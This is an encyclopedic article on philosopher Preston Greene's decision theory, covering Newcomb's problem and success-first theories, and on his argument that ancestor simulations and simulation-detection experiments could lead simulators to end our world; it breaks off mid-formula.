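# Preston Greene on Simulation Risk, Rational Choice and the Ethics of Time

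## Preston Greene and his account of rational choice

Preston Greene is a philosopher who writes on rational choice, ethics and how people weigh the past against the future. His best-known argument, in *The termination risks of simulation science* (2020), is that a civilisation which simulates its own ancestors, or runs experiments to find out whether it is a simulation, may lead whoever runs its world to switch it off. He took his doctorate at Rutgers in 2013 under Andy Egan, then moved to Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. A correction to a paper in the journal *Synthese* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2024) gives his affiliation as NTU's philosophy department, but the department's *Faculty Members* page does not name him. None of the twenty or so titles under his name on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, concerns risks from AI.

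Greene's dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), already contains the idea behind his later work on choice. In standard theories, a rational agent chooses whatever looks best at the moment of choice, and most philosophers also accept that people may rationally care more about future experiences than past ones. Greene argued that both this way of choosing and this preference leave agents worse off than they need be. He thought rationality should benefit whoever has it, and he likened the project to self-help books, which offer techniques for reaching one's goals, whatever they are.

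### Newcomb's problem

The test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already predicted the player's choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing.

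Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in the game-show version in *The philosopher's paradox*. One-boxers find the million 99 times in 100, so they average $990,000. Two-boxers get $1,000 99 times in 100 and $1,001,000 the other time, so they average $11,000. But the contents of the opaque box are fixed before anyone chooses, so a player who takes both boxes always leaves with $1,000 more than they would have by taking one.

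According to evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent picks the act that, taken as evidence, gives the best expected outcome. One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so evidential decision theorists one-box. According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent picks the act whose expected effects are best. Let *q* be the player's credence (degree of belief) that the million is there. The choice doesn't affect whether it is there, so one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *q*, so causal decision theorists two-box.

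Arguments of the form "it's better either way" can mislead. A student who decides not to study because she'll have more fun that way whether or not she passes is ignoring the effect of studying on whether she passes. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses this example to separate several senses in which a state of the world can be independent of an act. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it. Causal independence is enough to make the argument valid under CDT, while EDT requires probabilistic independence.

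Evidential decision theorists taunt their causal opponents, who end up poorer in Newcomb's problem, by asking "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) argues that the taunt has some force but that evidential decision theorists are not entitled to it. He considers a variant in which the predictor works as before but the player sees what is in both boxes before choosing. Taking only the big box now gives the player no further evidence about the million, because they can already see whether it is there. The evidential decision theorist therefore takes the extra thousand, just as the causal one does. The predictor foresees this, so both usually find the big box empty. The people who do well are those who would leave the thousand behind even though they can see it. Frank Arntzenius has called such people "insane", but Greene set out to explain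 why they might be rational.

### Decision theory as experiment

Greene proposes treating decision theory as an experimental science whose experiments are all thought experiments. Just as a pharmacologist varies a drug and observes what happens to the disease, a decision theorist should vary something about the agent and deduce from the description of the problem how well agents then do. Axioms can come afterwards, whereas the usual method starts with axioms that seem intuitive and derives results from them.

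Greene finds a precedent in the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Under orthodox game theory, the game has two equally good solutions and the players should pick at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and win much more often. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is rational, even if nobody can derive it from first principles.

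The result then depends on what the experimenter varies. If the experimenter varies the act and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause, including the prediction, people who accept the thousand end up a thousand richer. This is true whether or not they can see into the boxes, so the result agrees with CDT's verdict in both versions. An evidential decision theorist can run a looser experiment that lets the prediction vary along with the act. One-boxers then do better in the classic version, but the experiment measures a correlation.

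Now suppose the experimenter varies the decision theory that the agent uses. The experiment has to begin earlier, when an agent could adopt one theory or another, so that the theory adopted can affect the prediction. Agents whose theory recommends one-boxing cause the predictor to expect it. In both the classic and transparent versions, they tend to get a million, while the rest tend to get a thousand. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if it counts a way of deciding as rational because its users tend to do best. Because this experiment relies only on cause and effect, he thinks a person can one-box in both versions and still share the general outlook of CDT.

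There is an obvious worry. Rational choice depends on what the agent believes, and nobody can run an experiment on a point of view. Nozick's original player merely has enormous confidence in the predictor, and no payout follows from confidence. Greene answers with what he calls an experimental resolution, which takes three steps:

1. Describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the decision requires, including probabilities and beliefs about what causes what.
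2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that the real chances match the agent's credences.
3. Deduce the average results of different acts, or of different decision theories, in that situation.

Greene points out that philosophers on all sides have been doing this without saying so. Anyone who grants that one-boxers tend to be richer has already assumed that the predictor really is reliable, not just that the player is confident it is. Greene accepts that some problems may not be resolvable in this way, but he thinks the theorist should use a resolution where one is available.

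A fair test of a decision theory must meet three conditions. First, the agent's beliefs must be accurate. A flu treatment does not fail because it does nothing for patients who wrongly think they have flu. Second, the agent must have unlimited processing power, since the question is what an agent should do when calculation takes no time or effort. Without this condition, the same method yields a theory for limited agents, with a time limit and a fixed level of ability built into the experiment. Third, rewards and penalties must not depend on which theory the agent holds. A demon that kills everyone who accepts CDT does not show that CDT is a worse theory, just as poisoning every patient who took a drug does not show that the drug is worse than a placebo. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor responds to the predicted choice and would pay one-boxers whatever theory they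 held.

### Why the one-boxer still smokes

A method that chased good averages wherever they appeared would go wrong in the Smoking Lesion. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking and lung cancer go together only because a single underlying condition, the lesion, tends to cause both. Whether or not she has cancer coming, she would prefer to smoke. Smokers in her world get more cancer than non-smokers, so EDT seems to advise her to abstain. (Some evidential decision theorists reply that Susan can already feel the urge to smoke, and that the act itself then tells her nothing new about the lesion.)

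Greene builds the experiment from Susan's beliefs. She thinks that neither her decision nor her way of deciding affects the lesion at any time, so in the resolution an independent process gives the lesion to some share of the population. The experimenter can vary people's acts or their decision theories without changing the cancer rate. Only their enjoyment of smoking changes, so Susan should smoke. The case differs from Newcomb's problem because the predictor there responds to how the agent decides, while the lesion does not.

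| | Classic Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Smoking Lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Smoke |
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Abstain, on the usual reading |
| Success-first | One-box | One-box | Smoke |

The method also helps with cases that are difficult for CDT. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo and waits there. As soon as the traveller inclines towards one city, the other looks safer, so the expected effects of each act keep shifting. Varying the decision theory gives a steadier result. Nearly everyone dies whatever theory they use, so the case favours none of them unless one city is more pleasant, in which case a good theory recommends spending the last day there. In Arif Ahmed's version, the traveller can pay $1 to let a coin decide, and Death cannot predict how the coin will land. Half of those who pay survive. A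 good theory therefore recommends paying, even though going to Aleppo because of the coin seems to have the same effects as simply going there, except that the traveller has a dollar less.

### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

When taunted that one-boxers end up richer, causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards an irrational choice, so one-boxers' wealth doesn't show that they are rational. Similarly, bad reasoners would get rich if an eccentric millionaire paid people to reason badly.

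Greene thinks this conflates two claims. The predictor may reward a choice that is in fact irrational, but it doesn't reward people *for* irrationality, because a prediction of one-boxing triggers the payment. A problem in which irrationality itself triggered it would be very different. Anyone who judges rationality by the effects of acts should therefore accept without qualification that rational agents end up poorer here. He adds that rational agents can fare badly even without a predictor. In Satan's Apple, a puzzle about an infinite series of choices, each slice of the apple is worth taking, but taking infinitely many brings disaster, so an agent who makes the best choice every time is ruined.

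That refutes a bad slogan, but a careful causal decision theorist never needed it. James Joyce, one of CDT's main defenders, grants that it would be better to be the type of person who one-boxes, but denies that this gives anyone a reason to one-box when choosing. By then, different amounts of money are available to the two players, and neither can change that. Greene's reply therefore depends on his positive case. He says that bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can all keep people from their goals, but that it is odd to count rationality as another such obstacle. Among agents who don't differ in luck, beliefs or abilities, he argues, those who do best ought to be the rational ones.

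This thought has some independent support. *Choosing how to choose* describes an agent who would instruct her stockbroker to choose differently from how she would choose herself, and it treats that conflict as a *prima facie* defect in her decision theory. A causal decision theorist who hears of the predictor in advance is in much the same position, because she would gladly become a one-boxer today but, if she can't, will two-box tomorrow. Still, no experiment of Greene's can show that theories rather than acts are the right thing to vary. He says as much when he traces the disagreement over Newcomb's problem to the choice of independent variable. His method clarifies the dispute and removes expected utility from it, but a philosopher who finds nothing odd in rational people ending up poor can follow every step and keep two-boxing.

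### The search for a theory that does it

Someone who accepts that a good theory should recommend one-boxing in both versions and smoking in the Smoking Lesion still has to say what that theory is. Greene considers the candidates and finds none of them fully satisfactory.

David Gauthier's "constrained maximizer" follows the plan that it would have been best to adopt at some earlier time. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan is to one-box if that time is before the prediction and to two-box if it is after. Gauthier never specifies the time, so his proposal gives no definite answer.

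Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" solves this through actual commitments. The agent resolves to follow the plan they see is best, and later acts on that resolution. This works for people who get advance warning. In the classic version of Newcomb's problem, however, the player first hears of the predictor after the prediction has been made and has had no chance to resolve anything, so even a resolute chooser takes both boxes.

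Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory replaces actual commitments with hypothetical ones. The agent picks a strategy *S*, which assigns an act to every decision problem she might meet, and she picks it from the standpoint of her initial credences, roughly what she would believe before any evidence came in. The best strategy is the one with the highest value of

CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) × *u*(*w*)

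where the sum runs over possible worlds *w*, *u*(*w*) is how good a world is, and *ic*(*w* : *S*) is her initial credence in that world given the strategy. Meacham leaves open whether "given" is evidential or causal, and Greene finds trouble both ways. On the evidential reading the theory fails the Smoking Lesion. On the causal reading Susan smokes, but whether a one-boxing strategy brings in the million depends on whether the agent adopts it before the prediction or after. Say the prediction falls at noon on 1 July 2017. An agent stripped of all her evidence has no idea what the date is.

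Suppose she nevertheless has some credence *p* that noon has not yet come, and that the predictor is almost perfect. If noon hasn't come, one-boxing gains her $999,000, the million minus the thousand. If it has, one-boxing costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better only if *p* × 999,000 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 1,000, which means *p* must be greater than 0.001. Greene doubts that a credence of this sort has any definite value. Even if it does, the verdict depends on details that should not matter. An agent who spreads her credence evenly over 30,000 possible days would two-box if the prediction came in the first four weeks and one-box if it came in the second month. Raising the small prize to $10,000 would raise the threshold to 0.01. In all these cases, agents whose theory plainly recommends one-boxing still get the million.

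In 2013 Greene proposed a theory of his own, "inceptive maximization", on which an agent should follow the plan that would have been best at the beginning. In the 2018 chapter he turns instead to functional decision theory (FDT), then a new proposal by Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Levinstein. FDT is the view that an agent should choose as if settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor has in effect worked out what the player's procedure will produce, so the player should one-box, because that output yields a million. This reasoning doesn't depend on any credence about dates. The lesion is not a prediction of Susan's procedure, so she can smoke. Greene says only that FDT might solve the problem he found in Meacham's theory, and that the experimental method is the best way to judge whether it does.

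His own approach has a limit that FDT seems to escape. If the prediction took place before the player was born, nothing about how she decides could have caused it. Greene says that an experiment on such a case studies whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. This fits poorly with the motivation for his project, because the boxes and the average payoffs are the same as in the ordinary version of the problem, and so is the answer to a two-boxer who asks why she isn't rich.

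### What non-philosophers choose

Some philosophers count it in EDT's favour that most ordinary people seem to one-box. When *Scientific American* invited readers to write in about the problem in 1974, 483 of 652 said they would one-box. In a 1979 experiment 17 of 19 participants one-boxed, and in a 1992 study by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky 65% of 40 participants did. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, by contrast, about 40% favoured two-boxing and 31% one-boxing.

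In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, Greene, Latham and colleagues (2024) ran two online experiments to test how firm the popular preference is. Participants imagined a game show whose host offers them $1,000. A machine that has made two million predictions without a mistake has already paid $1,000,000 into their bank account if it predicted that they would refuse the offer. Refusing corresponds to one-boxing and accepting to two-boxing.

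In the first experiment, 84 of 99 participants (85%) one-boxed. In the second, 61 of 92 (66%) two-boxed. The second experiment's story said that the machine used information collected before the show, to discourage the idea that the choice affects the past. Participants also answered four comprehension questions instead of two, and the new ones covered what happens when the machine is wrong. The researchers also recruited through Prolific instead of Mechanical Turk. They think the extra questions explain most of the difference, because Shafir and Tversky had also tried to rule out backwards causation and still found that most people one-boxed. On their account, people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal link, and stop doing so once they have to think about the machine's mistakes.

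That is plausible, but the design cannot confirm it, since all three changes were made at once. Exclusions for failing attention checks or comprehension questions also removed 244 of 343 people from the first analysis and 228 of 320 from the second. The results still show that the popular verdict on Newcomb's problem swings with small changes in presentation, which makes it a poor foundation for EDT or anything else. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *how to not do decision theory backwards*, objects on principle to treating intuitions about particular cases as direct support for a decision theory. Greene's case for one-boxing rests on what the agents get, so it does not need those intuitions.

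The researchers also tested for a distinction that is very important to Joyce. A causal decision theorist takes the thousand but would be delighted to learn that she had refused it, since that would mean she was almost certainly rich. Participants were asked to imagine waking after a hard night out, unable to remember their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers hoped to learn that they had two-boxed, as did 9 of 15 in the first. Most ordinary two-boxers do not seem to reach their choice by Joyce's reasoning, although the question came straight after the choice and some people may have wanted to be consistent.

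The study also relates to Greene's work on time. Two-boxers say that the money is already there or not and that no one can influence the past. People give a similar reason for caring less about pains that are over. Greene and colleagues therefore expected two-boxers to show more future bias, the preference for having pleasures ahead and pains behind, but two-boxers did not. In the first experiment, 40% of two-boxers and 36% of one-boxers were future-biased, and in the second, 38% and 42% were. People can evidently treat the past as irrelevant to a decision and still care about what happened.

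## The danger of creating ancestor simulations

Greene's argument about simulations turns on a choice much like the one in Newcomb's problem, where deciding to act is evidence about something that the act can't change. It starts from the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of the simulators' own history, or of a variant of it, with conscious inhabitants. Bostrom argued that at least one of these claims is true:

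1. Almost all civilisations die out before they can create ancestor simulations.
2. Almost none of the civilisations that could create them choose to do so.
3. We are almost certainly living in one.

A single computer could simulate all of human history a million times a second, by an estimate that Greene calls conservative. If even a modest share of civilisations ran such simulations, simulated histories would far outnumber unsimulated ones, and nearly everyone with experiences like ours would be simulated.

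Bostrom needs two assumptions to get from that count to a conclusion about us. The first is that minds can run on computers, because a mental state depends on the right computational structure and not on brain tissue. Greene says that most philosophers of mind accept this. It is less certain that anyone could build such minds in large numbers. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, gives only about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious inhabitants will become feasible, even if technology keeps advancing. The second assumption is a principle of indifference. If simulated worlds far outnumber unsimulated ones and nobody inside can tell them apart, we should think we are probably in a simulated one. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, defends this kind of reasoning by pointing out that if everyone in that position guessed that they had come too early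 to be simulated, almost everyone would be wrong.

None of this shows which of the three claims is true. Greene reports that Bostrom recommended splitting one's confidence among them, which gives about a one-in-three chance that we are simulated. More recently, Bostrom has spoken only of a "substantial probability", to avoid implying more precision than he has.

Greene insists that this is an empirical claim, unlike sceptical puzzles about evil demons or brains in vats. A sceptic challenges us to say how we know that some strange hypothesis is false, which gives nobody a reason to believe it. Bostrom, by contrast, starts from ordinary beliefs about where technology is going and derives evidence for a surprising claim about the world. Even if true, that claim would not make most of our beliefs false. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objected that the argument needs premises as secure as "I possess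 two real human hands". Greene replies, following David Chalmers, that we have hands either way, and that in a simulation they would consist of bits.

A better objection is that our evidence about computers comes from a world that may itself be simulated. Bostrom answers that if we are in a simulation, the third claim is true, and if we aren't, we can trust the evidence and the argument holds.

### Why simulators might end a nested world

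If we could be simulated, simulated people could perhaps build simulations too, but not without limit, because the basement level has to do the computing for every level. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that simulating even one technologically mature civilisation might take too much computing power, and that we might then expect our world to end just before we reached that stage. Greene develops this remark in the first half of *The termination risks of simulation science*, which appeared online in 2018 and in print in 2020.

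If you used your computer to simulate yourself working at your computer, the simulated computer would have to simulate you again, and the program would never finish. Greene calls this the hanging problem. Leaving out unimportant detail doesn't solve it, since each copy still contains another. Even a nested world that avoided an infinite loop would use so much computing capacity that the simulators couldn't run many such worlds at once, as they would probably want to.

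Programmers today usually have the system kill a program that loops forever or exhausts its memory. If we likewise wrote our ancestor simulations to stop just before their inhabitants started their own, that would be evidence that our own simulators, if we have any, did the same. If we instead allowed a fixed number of levels, we would have to wonder whether ours was the last one allowed. People about to start ancestor simulations also have more reason than anyone else to think that they are already simulated, because their civilisation has nearly ruled out both extinction and lack of interest, which leaves the third of Bostrom's claims.

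Simulators could alter a nested world instead of ending it, perhaps by changing its physics so that powerful computers failed, or by changing its people so that they never wanted to build simulations. Greene thinks this would often defeat the purpose. One obvious use for ancestor simulations is to find out what would have happened had the past gone differently. Greene calls these counterfactual historical simulations. To learn what caused the First World War, researchers would simulate the period an enormous number of times with varied starting conditions and look for trends. Large departures from natural law or human psychology would make the data useless, which Greene calls the relevance problem. Simulators who only wanted entertainment would not have this problem, but they would need only a few runs, while research takes a great many. Greene infers that if we are simulated, we are at least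 as likely to be in a simulation made for research as in one made for entertainment.

Greene's own example raises a difficulty, though. A simulation built to explain the First World War has served its purpose long before anyone inside it can simulate anything. The simulators might stop it then, whatever its inhabitants do. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, expect most simulations to end once they have served their purpose. If the simulators leave it running, later changes to it won't spoil the data they wanted. Greene's argument works best for simulators who are still collecting data when their subjects become able to build simulations.

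### Margaret's choice

Greene uses a simplified case to ask what a rational person should do about the risk. Margaret, a computer scientist, is writing a program that will run millions of simulations of her past, each with different starting conditions and chance events. Each run takes a few seconds, but the Margaret inside it cannot tell it from the basement level. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run simulations of her own. Simulated Margarets who decide against it live out a natural lifespan. Margaret has finished the program and would love to see the results, but if she is simulated herself, running it will kill her.

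| | Margaret is at the basement level | Margaret is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the program | 1 | −1 |
| She refrains | 0 | 0 |

These values make the results as good as her death is bad, which is deliberately generous to running the program.

Margaret's choice is evidence about where she is. A simulated Margaret has the same reasons as the original, so whatever one of them decides, the other has probably decided too. Assume that the program creates a million simulated Margarets and that all of them choose as she does. If she runs it, she is one of 1,000,001 Margarets who do, and only one of those is at the basement level. The evidential expected value of running it is

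(1 − 1,000,000) / 1,000,001 ≈ −0.999998

and the value of refraining is 0. Under EDT she should refrain, and would have to do so even if the program made only two copies.

Under CDT, Margaret's choice depends on her credence *p* that running the program would end her. Running it is worth (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*, and not running it is worth 0, so running it is better only if *p* is below 0.5. But *p* depends on what she expects to do. She knows that the basement-level Margaret finished the program, because she is either that Margaret or a product of the program, but she doesn't know whether that Margaret ran it. With a million matching copies, *p* is almost exactly her credence that she will run it herself. If she is 90% sure that she will, running it is worth about −0.8 and she has reason to stop. If she then becomes 90% sure that she won't, running it is worth about 0.8 and she has reason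 to go ahead. The two options are equally good only when she is 50% sure, where both are worth 0.

The traveller in Death in Damascus faces a similar dilemma. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce would say that CDT recommends neither running the program nor refraining, and Joyce holds that either act is then permissible. Greene objects that, on the same analysis, the traveller should not pay for the coin toss. He also points to the Psychopath Button, a case by his doctoral supervisor Andy Egan. A man can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but believes that only a psychopath would press it. If he is initially confident that he isn't one, CDT favours pressing, which Egan considered a counterexample to CDT. Greene agrees that running Margaret's program is intuitively irrational.

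So Margaret should refrain. If she expects to refrain for reasons that would be equally strong at the basement level, she should infer that the basement-level Margaret also refrains, so there are no simulated Margarets and she isn't one. She has little reason to write the program.

Greene's appeal to intuition here is odd, since he offered his experiments as an improvement on it. But those experiments do not clearly support his verdict when applied to Margaret. A player's theory can influence Newcomb's predictor, but Margaret cannot put herself at the basement level by adopting a theory. If she is simulated, the original Margaret ran the program before the simulated one existed. If she adopts a theory that recommends running it, she gains 1 at the basement level and loses 1 in a simulation, so the experimenter is back at 1 − 2*p*, with nothing to determine *p*.

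The experimenter could begin earlier and vary the original Margaret's theory. If she adopts one that recommends running the program, she creates a million copies who also hold it, and the theory's users do terribly on average. But the original gains 1, and her copies enter the experiment only as its products. By the standard that Greene applied to predictions made before a player's birth, this experiment doesn't test a simulated Margaret's rationality.

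FDT links the original Margaret's choice to her copies' choices. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and the original and her copies all compute the same one. If its output is to run the program, the original creates a million copies who make the same choice and die as a result. If its output is to refrain, there are no copies. So if Margaret doesn't know which one she is, and thinks a simulated life cut short is worse than none, she should want the output to be to refrain. Greene's advice therefore fits EDT or FDT much better than it fits his own test.

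### From Margaret to the actual world

Unlike Margaret, we are not certain that nesting leads to termination. Greene thinks this changes little, because the harm of the world ending is many times greater than the benefit of running simulations. If it is *D* times greater, running them is worthwhile under CDT only when *p* is below 1/(1 + *D*). This threshold is 0.5 when *D* is 1, but about 0.001 when *D* is 1,000.

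He adds what he calls the scientific-conduct premise, that it isn't rational to run an experiment unless the chance that it will destroy us is exceedingly small. He draws a comparison with the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. Before it opened, some people feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes, but a safety group concluded in 2003 that they posed no threat. Greene says that if the group had found a 1% chance of disaster, or even 0.001%, the rewards would have had to be extreme for the work to go on, and physicists would have had to show that nothing safer could bring similar benefits.

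That is a demanding standard. Someone who gives the simulation hypothesis a one-in-three chance could keep the overall risk below 0.001% only by thinking it less than 0.003% likely that simulators end worlds like ours for nesting. Nobody has grounds for such confidence, and they would be hard to get. Physicists could check the collider's safety against cosmic rays, which Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, notes already collide at far higher energy densities than accelerators reach. There is no comparable record of civilisations that switched on ancestor simulations and survived, so under Greene's premise the ban might never lift.

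Greene considers several ways our situation might differ from Margaret's. Simulators might tolerate some nested simulations. Margaret could then assign a lower probability to termination if she knew how many levels they allowed, but we don't know the number, and the risk stays significant unless it is very large. Simulators might also prefer to use all their computing power on worlds that don't run simulations of their own.

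Termination might not be so bad if our simulators felt morally bound to upload us to a paradise afterwards. Greene replies that people's moral beliefs already vary so widely that we can't predict those of our simulators, and for now he considers the hope of paradise comparable to speculative theology. A referee suggested that losing a simulated world matters less than losing the basement level, since sentient life would continue elsewhere. Greene answers that many cosmologists think sentient life would also continue elsewhere if we are at the basement level, because the universe is probably infinite and contains many beings just like us.

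The possibility that simulators are reckless, or don't mind the risk, is harder to dismiss. Margaret infers that she isn't simulated because she expects the original to reason as she does, but if the technology became cheap, individuals could use it whatever everyone else decided. Greene replies that the same holds for nuclear weapons and destructive nanobots. Either civilisations tend to destroy themselves with such technologies, in which case Bostrom's first claim is true, or they learn to control them, in which case they would control ancestor simulations too.

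But control would have to be almost perfect. Suppose that 999 civilisations in 1,000 refrain and the other one runs a million histories like ours. Simulated histories then outnumber unsimulated ones by 1,000 to 1. Turchin and colleagues expect at least some civilisations to accept the danger. Saad, assuming that conscious simulations become feasible, estimates only about a 5% chance that humans would enforce a universal ban. Reckless simulators undermine Greene's inference that we are at the basement level. But they also make us more likely to be simulated even if we refrain, which, as he points out, strengthens the reasons to refrain.

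Finally, if ancestor simulations can contain further ancestor simulations, the computation they need has no limit unless someone imposes one. A giant computer that proves theorems, or even one that simulates billions of people in bliss, needs a limited and in principle predictable amount. If simulators worry about how much computation we use, perhaps we should also avoid population growth, space travel and large computers of every kind, and Greene accepts that these may carry some risk.

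How simulators would impose it is the weakest part of the case. Bostrom says they could stop simulated civilisations from using excessive computing power, or end a civilisation soon after it began to do so, without necessarily ending the individuals in it. He adds that, unless the basement level allows infinite computation, most civilisations may be simulated ones that never run genuine simulations of their own. Greene's relevance problem gives simulators a reason not to interfere, but a weaker one if they can interfere discreetly. Bostrom imagines superintelligent simulators inventing details as needed and patching inconsistencies. They might let us build our machines and give us plausible results from ancestor simulations that never ran.

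These possibilities lower the risk, but not nearly to the level Greene's premise requires. They matter more to someone who rejects the premise and weighs harms against benefits instead, because simulators who can easily step in have less need to destroy anything.

### Shutdown as an existential risk

Well before Greene, researchers had listed simulation shutdown among the existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom put it third in a rough ranking of ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and a nuclear war and just ahead of badly programmed superintelligence. He thought it would be intellectually dishonest to leave it out while nobody had refuted the simulation argument. He also noted that our own actions might prompt a shutdown, but he didn't analyse how we should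 choose in light of that risk. Greene identified one such action, creating ancestor simulations, and analysed the decision whether to take it.

Turchin and colleagues rank ten possible causes of termination and put computational overload first. In the second, the owners of a simulation built to study the origin of artificial general intelligence (AGI) close it soon after AGI appears, because the AGI would start running simulations of its own. They say humanity will face Greene's puzzle as it approaches AGI, when it must decide whether to let the system create simulations and end those that become nested. They would permit simulations of past minds only if those minds went on to an afterlife.

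They also think our simulators may well not be human. The puzzle is then weaker, because aliens needn't share our reasons, and our decision to refrain is little evidence of what they would decide. They suggest that FDT could link the two decisions if the aliens used the same decision logic, but concede that in an infinite universe some risk-takers would run simulations anyway. Their forecast that most of the likely kinds of simulation will end within a few hundred years depends on a long series of guesses about what simulators want.

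Saad treats excess computing as one of several triggers for shutdown. Simulators might also end any simulation in which a superintelligent system appeared or seemed likely to appear, for fear that it would escape into their world. Building such systems would then raise the risk of shutdown, though Saad notes that they might reduce other risks.

Even a shutdown that we can't influence would matter to people who prioritize the far future. A small constant risk each year compounds, so it reduces the expected value of later centuries much more than that of the next few decades. At 0.1% a year, our world would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Saad also considers whether people might one day have reason to cause a shutdown, if the future was expected to contain far more suffering than happiness. He warns that acting too early could be a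 grave mistake, and compares it to jumping off a slowly leaking ship while someone might still repair it or find a lifeboat.

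## The danger of testing whether we are simulated

Nobody can build an ancestor simulation yet, but physicists have proposed experiments, called simulation probes, to find out whether we live in one. In the second half of *The termination risks of simulation science*, Greene argues that a successful probe might also lead simulators to end our world.

### The cosmic-ray test

The proposal that prompted Greene came from Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*. They started from a method physicists already use to study the strong nuclear force, which acts among protons and neutrons. The method replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points. Physicists can simulate only regions a few femtometres across (a proton is about one femtometre, or 10⁻¹⁵ metres), but the regions have been growing. They asked what people inside a universe-sized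 version would see if the simulators used a cubic grid and the form of the method that needs the least computing power.

A grid limits how much energy a particle can have, and a finer grid allows more. Near the limit, a particle's behaviour also depends on its direction of travel, because a cubic grid is not the same in every direction. Both effects are far too small to notice at ordinary energies, so researchers would look for them in the most energetic cosmic rays, the particles that reach Earth from space.

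Cosmic rays become much rarer above a certain very high energy. The usual explanation is that more energetic particles lose energy in collisions with the faint radiation left over from the early universe. If a grid caused the drop instead, its points would be about 10⁻²⁷ metres apart, and the most energetic rays would arrive unevenly from different directions, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. If the grid is much finer, collisions remove the rays that would show this pattern. A null result would therefore show only that any grid has a spacing smaller than about 10⁻²⁷ metres.

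Beane and colleagues doubted that simulators would leave the distortion produced by a grid uncorrected. Physicists today already correct for much of it, so probably only the earliest simulations would lack such corrections. Still, simulators with finite resources cannot shrink the grid spacing to zero, so in principle their subjects might always be able to detect the simulation. The idea still appears in *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, which includes the limits of a computational grid, rounding errors in physical laws, and resource-saving shortcuts that we would observe as quantum phenomena.

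### Why a discovery might end the world

Greene compares a probe to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. If the gun doesn't fire, which he calls the boring result, the player has weak evidence that it is empty. If it fires, the shocking result, the shot proves that the gun was loaded but kills the player. Playing is rational only if the boring result is worth a great deal.

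Greene thinks we would learn almost nothing from a probe that found nothing unusual, because there are many ways to live in a simulation without being able to detect it, and because a program could produce any observation. In 2017, the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin showed that classical computers cannot quickly simulate certain quantum systems, and some news outlets reported this as proof that our world is not simulated. Greene answers that simulators need only reproduce what we observe, not the quantum systems we believe are behind it. According to Scientific American's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, which covered a public debate, David Chalmers likewise said that we will never get proof that we aren't simulated, because simulators could fake the evidence.

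Greene argues that the shocking result, an anomaly, would settle the matter: either our instruments have picked up a real feature of a simulated world or the program is feeding us an illusion, and we are simulated either way. This conclusion is too hasty, because space at the basement level might also have a grid. Chalmers is more cautious in *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, an extract from his book *Reality+* published in Nautilus. He would probably be convinced if simulators lifted the Sydney Harbour Bridge into the air and turned it upside down, but he wouldn't have absolute proof, since we might live in an unsimulated world with very powerful wizards. Greene's warning applies even without proof, as long as a discovery convinces enough people to change what they do.

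People at the basement level who ran the same experiment would find no evidence of a simulation, so once simulated people find some, their history departs from the one the simulators wanted to study. Suppose the simulators are running a counterfactual historical simulation to learn how world wars affect political systems. If its inhabitants learn that they are simulated, and this significantly changes what they do, the data become unreliable and the simulators have a reason to end the simulation. Greene allows one exception for simulators who want to see how people react to the discovery.

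Philosophical argument doesn't carry this risk. Bostrom's simulation argument relies on beliefs about the future of computing that people at the basement level could also hold. They could come to accept it just as we might, so it doesn't make the two histories diverge.

### How small the risk would have to be

Greene gives no figures, but a rough calculation (not his) shows what the decision depends on. Let *s* be the probability that we are simulated, *d* the chance that the probe detects it if we are, and *t* the chance that the simulators end our world because of the discovery. Let *K* be the value of the knowledge and *L* the loss from termination. If a null result is worth nothing and there are no false alarms, the expected value of the probe is

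*s* × *d* × (*K* − *t* × *L*)

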